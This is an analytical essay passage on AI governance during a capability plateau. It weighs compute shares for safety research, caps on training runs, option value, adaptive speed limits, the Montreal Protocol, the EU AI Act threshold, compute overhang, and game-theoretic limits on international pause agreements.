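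| Use of compute | Safety share, s | S after a year | Hazard after a year, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers get everything | 0% | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Usual shares | 5% | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| Safety share doubles | 10% | 1.25 | 0.29 |
| The AI Futures Project's example minimum | 25% | 1.67 | 0.19 |
| Safety gets all the capability research compute | 55% | 2.23 | 0.11 |

The first row corresponds to the AI Futures Project's simplest pause. That pause may be a sensible stopgap when the next model could be catastrophic. When capability has plateaued, the pause doesn't prevent any dangerous step and halves the speed of safety research, so it leaves people less safe than no pause.

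In the last row, the hazard after a year is less than a third of what it is with the usual shares. How much that matters depends on how dangerous existing models are. If capability never changes again and safety knowledge keeps growing, the hazard falls towards zero and its total over all future months is finite. That total is 11.6 times the starting monthly hazard with the usual shares, and about 6 times if developers give safety research 55% of compute for one year and then go back to 5%.

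| Starting hazard per month | Chance of catastrophe, usual shares | Chance of catastrophe, one year at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00235 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.01 | 11% | 6% |
| 0.12 | 75% | 52% |
| 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The starting hazard in the first row is Gan's figure for the weakest model in the scenario. Moving the compute reduces the risk from that model by 1.3 percentage points. Gan finds that the same one-year transfer, at the same starting point, cuts the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, from 75% to 15%, when capability then rises all the way to 1. The research is equally productive in both cases, but it prevents far more when capability is rising because most of the danger comes from stronger models that don't exist yet and would never be built on a permanent plateau.

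Flat returns therefore reduce the value of safety research too, but it can still lower the hazard from models already in use, and that benefit doesn't depend on g. Somebody who puts the present hazard at 0.12 a month has an excellent reason to want more compute for safety research, and a much stronger one than somebody who puts it at 0.00235. Developers still have to apply what they learn. They can update a model that runs on their own servers, but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

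### Would the freed compute go there?

A cap on training runs doesn't oblige anyone to spend the leftover compute on safety. The AI Futures Project sees two main uses for it, safety research and serving more customers, and only the second brings in money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors its compute is "a single, fungible pool" and that demand has historically exceeded supply. It also cites Anthropic figures in which safety accounts for about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. A company in that position will probably sell most of the compute a cap frees, or use it to look for better methods.

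This is why the AI Futures Project wants a minimum share of compute to go to safety research. But a regulator can't easily distinguish safety research from capability research, and much work is both. On a plateau, a developer has a particular reason to present capability research as safety research, since better methods are its main hope of progress. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and share the findings with its rivals. But companies may then keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capability research, and raising it once the rules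 work.

Gan's second paper compares taking the compute from customers with taking it from capability research. In the main scenario, which option sacrifices less depends on how much of the compute customers could use once the developer has finished its capability research. If they could use all of it, delaying the end of that research would be a large loss, so taking compute from customers sacrifices less. But if doubling the compute for capability research speeds it up by less than about 24%, taking compute from that research sacrifices less, however much customers could use.

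That condition is close to flat returns, and part of the cheap-pause argument still holds under it. Moving compute to safety research from research that achieves little sacrifices little progress. The benefit to safety research doesn't shrink as g falls, at least for the hazard of existing models, so the symmetry objection doesn't apply to this transfer.

Customers could have had the compute that goes to safety research, though. Gan values services by the square root of the compute behind them. By that measure, raising the customers' share of compute from 45% to 95% would make their services about 45% more valuable, and a government that sends the freed half to safety research gives up that gain. The loss is small only if customers can't use the extra compute, or if developers would otherwise have kept using it for useless research.

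It's also unclear why moving compute to safety research requires a cap. A government could require developers to use 25% of their compute for safety and let them decide where to find it. Developers who know that returns are flat will cut useless training runs on their own. A cap helps mainly if developers keep scaling because they are mistaken about returns or competing with rivals, since they might then take the safety compute from serving customers instead of from training.

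### Does safety research need stronger models?

A pause can come too early if researchers don't yet have the right models to study. Amodei thinks this was true in 2023, when people who proposed a pause had no good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. Amodei compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But Amodei calls today's models an almost endless gold mine for this research, so the argument no longer counts against slowing down.

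Stronger models may also be more useful for safety research. The AI Futures Project would rather have extra time late in AI's development than early, partly because smarter AI systems could then help with alignment and governance.

Gan tests how much this matters by asking when, during the 18 months, a year-long pause for safety research would reduce risk the most. The best time is the very beginning, even if the strongest model makes safety research three times as productive as the weakest does. If half of what researchers learn from the weakest model no longer applies to the strongest, the best start moves to month 2.1, but the gain from waiting is negligible. When both are true, the best start moves to month 9.2, and the pause cuts the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 points instead of 44.8. The models already in use may also become too dangerous before the pause begins, which limits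 how long it can be delayed.

The objection is much weaker on a plateau, because there is no point in waiting for a much stronger model if none is coming. In Gan's equations, knowledge goes out of date only as capability advances, so what researchers learn on a plateau stays useful for as long as the plateau lasts.

The objection applies again if the plateau ends suddenly. Suppose a method discovered after a year takes capability from 0 to 1 on Gan's scale. If everything researchers learned still applies, the new model's hazard is 36% of its unprotected level with the usual safety share, and 11% if safety research had 55% of compute during that year. If only half of the knowledge applies, the figures are 60% and 33%. Extra compute for safety is worth having in both cases. But if the new system works so differently that nothing carries over, the hazard stays at its unprotected level with either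 share. This is a reason for anyone who expects the danger to come from a different kind of AI, as Byrnes does, to be less hopeful about what safety research on today's language models can achieve, however much time and compute it gets.

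## Is a cap worth having because it can be tightened later?

To enforce a cap on training, a government needs inspectors, a list of who owns which chips, and a law that lets it stop a run. If the plateau ends, a government that already has these can tighten its cap without having to set them up first. So a cap that does little today might still be worth having, even if the symmetry objection holds for the next training run.

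### The value of deciding later

In economics, option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed the idea for decisions about wild land, which people can clear at any time but can't easily restore.

*Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains option value with the example of a forest. Suppose clearing the forest now is worth 200 and clearing it later is worth 140. Keeping it for good is worth either 320 or 60, with equal probability, depending on what researchers find in it. An owner who has to decide today clears the forest, because keeping it is worth only 190 on average. An owner who can wait for the finding keeps the forest if it is worth 320 and otherwise clears it for 140, which is worth 230 on average. The option value is 30, the gain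 over clearing now.

For a training run that a government could allow now or later, the formula is

option value = E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0)

X is the value of the run minus its expected harm, and E is the average over what the government might learn. The formula leaves out the cost of the delay. Fisher (1997) proves in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that an expression of this form can't be negative, because choosing after the news arrives is at least as good as choosing before it.

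Let V' be $100 million a point, as usual, but let R' be either $50 million or $200 million a point with equal probability. If the run gains g points, X is either $50 million·g or −$100 million·g, and averages −$25 million·g. A government that could not revise its decision would forbid the run. One that waits to learn R' can allow the run if R' turns out to be $50 million, which makes waiting worth $25 million·g on average. That is $250 million at g = 10 and $25 million at g = 1. The option value of holding back the next run is therefore proportional to g, and the symmetry objection applies to it in full.

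The objection doesn't apply to the ability to act later if returns become steep, because the harm at stake then depends on future returns. Fisher adds that postponing a decision has value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting and can still choose afterwards.

The same reasoning can favour doing nothing. The OECD chapter notes that both warming and spending on emissions control are irreversible. With AI, nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and a government can't recover what it spent on an inspectorate. The chapter also cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than estimating the ordinary values correctly.

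### A speed limit that changes as people learn

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to new technologies. People learn by doing, as they scale a technology up and observe its effects, but the technology may turn out to be dangerous. They also learn by waiting, because some side effects take years to appear, but waiting delays the benefits.

In the model, a firm decides at each date how far to scale a technology and can never scale it back. The technology is either good, so society gains from more of it, or bad, so society loses. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks, because it keeps a large share of the gains or bears a small share of the harm.

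An adaptive speed limit sets a maximum scale for each date. The maximum is the scale the regulator would choose if it were in charge of the technology and had only its own information. The firm may scale up to that limit without paying anything, but no further. When new information arrives, the regulator can let the limit rise faster or slower.

Their first theorem is that no other scheme, including a tax, gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the firm may learn and however willing it is to take risks. A firm that stops short of the limit must have learned something worrying or have some other reason for caution. Since society is more cautious than the firm, society is also better off when the firm stops.

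For technologies with a finite number of levels, the second theorem shows that only one scheme with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit, would never give the regulator a reason to replace it later. This matters for a cap that a government intends to tighten, because developers will ignore a plan they expect the government to abandon.

The theorems describe the form of a good limit but don't determine how high it should be, so a limit far above any planned run would also count as a speed limit. If flat returns cut every benefit and harm in the model to a tenth but left learning unchanged, the scaling return would cancel here too, and the best path for the limit would stay the same.

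The model depends heavily on irreversibility. Because the firm can't scale back, the limit never falls, and tightening it can only mean letting it rise more slowly or not at all. Real AI development is partly reversible. A developer can withdraw an AI model if nobody has copied it, but can't make researchers forget how they built it.

*Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), found that an adjustable quota is better than a fixed one only if the regulator also learns. If the regulator's beliefs don't change, a fixed quota combined with a fixed fee works best. The paper also explains that a tax can fail badly because a firm that sees no disaster grows more confident and keeps going, although a regulator with the same evidence would stop. A long plateau without accidents could easily produce this confidence.

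Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight, because stronger systems hadn't caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### What is an early regime worth?

Suppose there is a 20% chance that returns turn steep, and that tightening in time would then avoid a loss of 100 (the units don't matter). Tightening succeeds with probability 0.6 if a regime already exists and 0.2 if the government has to start from nothing. The regime is then worth

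0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2) × 100 = 8

A government should build the regime early if that costs less than 8. The calculation doesn't use today's g, so flat returns don't reduce the benefit as long as they might end. If 20% is too low, as the record of failed plateau claims suggests, the regime is worth more, reaching 20 at even odds.

The gap between a 0.6 chance of success with a regime already in place and a 0.2 chance without one depends on whether a government can build a regime before the danger arrives. The European Union published its AI Act in July 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. OpenAI's loss curve went from nearly flat to steep within months. In an emergency, though, a government might manage something cruder, such as ordering a few large companies to stop. If that raised the chance of success without a regime to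 0.5, the regime would be worth only 2.

Tightening may also be harder when it matters. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that very capable AI will be so profitable that companies will lobby fiercely against a pause. Such AI would also help small teams do research in secret, and they are harder to catch than a large laboratory. Dickens hopes that lost jobs will turn the public against AI strongly enough to outweigh this. A similar problem arises on a smaller scale whenever returns turn steep. If g rises from 1 to 10, a cap forgoes ten times as much value, so a government that enforced it easily on the plateau may find it very difficult to enforce afterwards.

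### Does the cap have to bind?

Most steps that make a cap easier to tighten later don't require anyone to stop a training run. A government can register chips, require developers to report their runs, hire people who understand the reports, and pass a law with a limit above any run developers now plan. The chances of success in this table are invented to illustrate what to compare.

| Regime in place when returns turn steep | Chance of tightening in time | Value of the option |
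|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0 |
| Chip register and reporting | 0.45 | 5 |
| The same, plus a limit above current runs | 0.55 | 7 |
| The same, but with a limit that binds | 0.60 | 8 |
| A binding limit that has lost public support | 0.40 | 4 |

The looser limit in the third row provides 7 of the 8 in benefit without stopping anyone, so the binding cap adds only 1. Being able to tighten it later justifies the binding cap only if it costs less than 1 more than the looser limit.

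Reporting may be the most valuable part of a cap. In METR's fit, OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, but the company didn't publish the figures until November. A government that relied on public information would have learned of the change nine months late. A duty to report losses and training compute could have revealed it much sooner, even without a limit on compute.

A binding cap gives a government some practice that a loose one can't. Courts rule on whether the law is valid, inspectors learn how developers evade it, and ministers find out whether they can refuse a powerful company. But if returns are flat, the company has little reason to fight, so stopping its training runs doesn't show whether the government could stop one worth billions.

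### The Montreal Protocol and the AI Act

The best-known example of limits that governments tightened on a schedule is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. It mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy ozone. The table gives the limits for developed countries, from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* and Enviropedia's *Montreal Protocol*.

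| Agreement | Limit on the main CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% below 1986 levels by 1994, and 50% below by 1998 or 1999 (the two sources differ) |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1995 |

Within five years, the members of the Montreal Protocol went from promising to halve CFCs to promising to end them, with an earlier deadline than the original one for halving. The terms agreed in London gave developing countries until 2010. The members also extended the treaty to other chemicals. According to NOAA, the American weather and oceans agency, the first agreement only froze production of halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. In London the members agreed to phase halons out by 2000, and in Copenhagen they moved that date forward. The title page of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists further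 changes in 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2007.

Developed countries didn't have to begin cutting CFCs until 1993. By then the members had already tightened the treaty twice, so they didn't need experience of deep cuts to do it. They did have a treaty with agreed baselines and regular meetings. This is some evidence that a mild early limit can provide most of the ability to tighten later, though we can't tell from one successful treaty how often that happens.

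The treaty also got easier to tighten as alternatives to CFCs became available. UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, credits the treaty with spurring their development. This advantage doesn't carry over to AI. A good alternative to a CFC cools a refrigerator without destroying ozone, but an alternative to training compute, such as a better method, produces the same capability and perhaps the same danger. The ozone treaty had a version of this problem too, because one group of substitutes, the HCFCs, did some damage of their own, and the schedule for ending their use runs to 2040.

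The closest existing mechanism for AI is in Article 51 of the AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the text reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, the Commission must amend this threshold when necessary to keep it up to date, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. It can do so by a delegated act, a legal measure that doesn't require a new law.

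Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the political pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by the following April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

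The argument from option value is weaker if governments may later choose badly. Fisher's proof that an option can't have negative value assumes that whoever decides later will choose the best action. A government under pressure from its own companies may use a flexible threshold to loosen the rules when it should tighten them. A fixed rule would then be safer, even though it gives up the option to tighten later.

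The AI Act also shows how much regulatory capacity a government can build without a cap. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In November, the Commission's AI Office presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An adaptive limit needs this kind of review, but the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

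### Practice, or a false alarm?

In the comments under the 2023 post on plateaus, Byrnes listed ways a pause might affect later policy. It could be "practice for later", and one political success might lead to another. But if nothing frightening happened, people might come to associate an AI pause with an "overreaction to a big nothing", which would make the next pause harder.

Someone who replied thought it dangerous to let fear of a false alarm guide safety decisions. They expected researchers to make useful progress during a pause, and suggested defining success in advance, for instance as a significant amount of new research. Byrnes agreed that it is foolish to blame people for sensible precautions, but thought people would blame politicians anyway and advocates should bear this in mind.

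The worry is stronger if returns have plateaued than it was in 2023. In the worked example, there is an 80% chance that returns never become steep, so a government that presents its cap as protection against imminent danger will probably look foolish. It could avoid much of that embarrassment by saying that it expects the cap to do little for now, and by publishing the conditions under which it would tighten or remove it.

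The covid-19 pandemic is a mixed precedent. Governments learned to develop and distribute vaccines much faster, but lockdowns also created organised opposition to public health measures. A cap on training runs would disturb ordinary people far less than a lockdown, and if returns are flat, most of them would never notice it. A backlash is therefore less likely, but the public would also have little reason to remember the cap as a success.

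If losing public support reduces the chance of later tightening from 0.6 to 0.4, as in the last row of the earlier table, the option is worth 4, which is less than a chip register and reporting provide on their own. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, and it could be positive or negative. The possible loss of support is a reason to prefer the looser limit unless the binding one has some other benefit.

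### What happens when a cap ends?

An early cap may also end badly, with a sudden jump in capability from the overhang of unused chips and methods.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a cap leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. The cap has to end suddenly, or developers have to find a way around it. Developers must also be able to catch up with where they would have been, instead of resuming at the old pace from where they stopped. AI Impacts expects them to catch up only partly, because a run of 10^28 FLOP goes better if the developer has already done one of 10^27, and a capped company has less revenue and attracts fewer researchers.

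The size of the jump depends on the scaling return. If the largest runs would have grown fivefold a year, then after three years under a fixed cap, developers are able to use 125 times as much compute, or 2.1 tenfold steps. With full catch-up, they gain 16.8 points at once if g is 8, but only 2.1 if g is 1. So someone who believes returns are flat has no reason to fear a large jump from unused chips.

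The danger is that returns could turn steep while the cap is in force. If someone finds a method that raises g from 1 to 8, using the idle chips would add 16.8 points, and companies will press hardest to end the cap just when ending it is most dangerous. OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026 may have been a similar effect on a smaller scale, though without a cap, if gw is right that it came from a backlog of research and unused compute.

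AI Impacts recommends safety tests for large runs, or a ceiling that rises gradually, over a ceiling that simply expires. If the ceiling rises threefold a year, after three years it is 27 times its original level. Developers are then held back by a factor of 4.6 instead of 125, and at g = 8 the sudden gain is about 5.3 points. A gradual ceiling is close to Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit. It holds back less capability in the meantime, so it provides less delay as well as less overhang.

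### How long can two rivals keep an agreement?

One country's cap may do little if another country continues without one, so the option to tighten may depend on an international agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long such an agreement could last between a leading country and a follower six months behind if both stop making their models more capable but keep adding chips.

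The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. This source runs out as the follower catches up, so it would need 12 months to match the leader if it secretly resumed development on the first day of the pause. If it resumed later, it would need less time, because it would have more chips and the leader's models would not have improved. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader would therefore have to discover the breach and respond.

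In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, but falls back to 1.0 if it does. Inspectors discover a secret advance at a rate of m findings a month, and w is the number of months in which a finding still comes early enough. The chance of escaping discovery is e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay if

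m ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

Compared with a race, a country gains 2.2 from a breach that goes unanswered and 1.5 from cooperation. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27·m, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. So m can be at most 0.0556, and w has to be at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Findings needed per month | Does cooperation hold? |
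|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

Cooperation can last until month 18.9 of the planned 36-month pause. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, when too little time remains for the follower to catch up before the pause ends. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. If responding to a breach takes two months, cooperation can last only until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, cooperation is worth more to them and can last until month 25.5.

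These dates illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts. Gan says that some of the national values have no evidence behind them, and that even while the agreement holds, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would miss a breach 68% of the time. But the general result matters for a cap that a government hopes to tighten later. Two countries can keep to their limits perfectly and still lose the ability to enforce them, because the limits don't cover chips.

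Flat returns could make such an agreement harder to keep. If they shrank every difference between these payoffs to a tenth, cheating would be as tempting as before relative to cooperation, since 2.2 and 1.5 would shrink by the same factor. But each country would be willing to pay only a tenth as much for monitoring, and the leader would need 69 months to respond instead of 6.89. Monitoring would still cost the same, so two governments might reasonably refuse to pay for it.

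Waiting until the plateau ends to sign an agreement could make cooperation harder, because the follower may by then have caught up with a leader that was making little progress. Gan finds that agreements between near equals are the hardest to sustain. Equals can cooperate until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is enough to be decisive, but they can't cooperate at all if six months is enough.

### When is the option worth its cost?

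A regime built early is worth having for its option value if

p·(q₁ − q₀)·L > K + J

Here p is the chance that returns become steep while the regime can still respond, q₁ and q₀ are the chances of tightening in time with and without the regime, and L is the loss avoided by tightening in time. K is the net cost of having the regime early, and J is the expected harm from a jump when the regime ends.

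In the original example the left side is 8, so a regime with K = 3 and J = 2, for a total cost of 5, passes easily. An international pause that lasts only as long as Gan's agreement, 18.9 months, does not pass. If the 20% chance of a steep turn is spread evenly over the next five years, the chance that it comes during the pause is 0.063, and the option is worth only about 2.5. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months and the option would be worth about 4.2, still less than 5. If a gradually rising limit also reduced J from 2 to 1, the total cost would fall to 4, and the longer agreement would just be worth it.

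A chip register in one country has a better chance of passing. It doesn't stop any training runs, so it creates no overhang and J is zero. It stays useful as long as the government keeps it up to date, and it could make monitoring cheaper if the two countries later agree to a pause.
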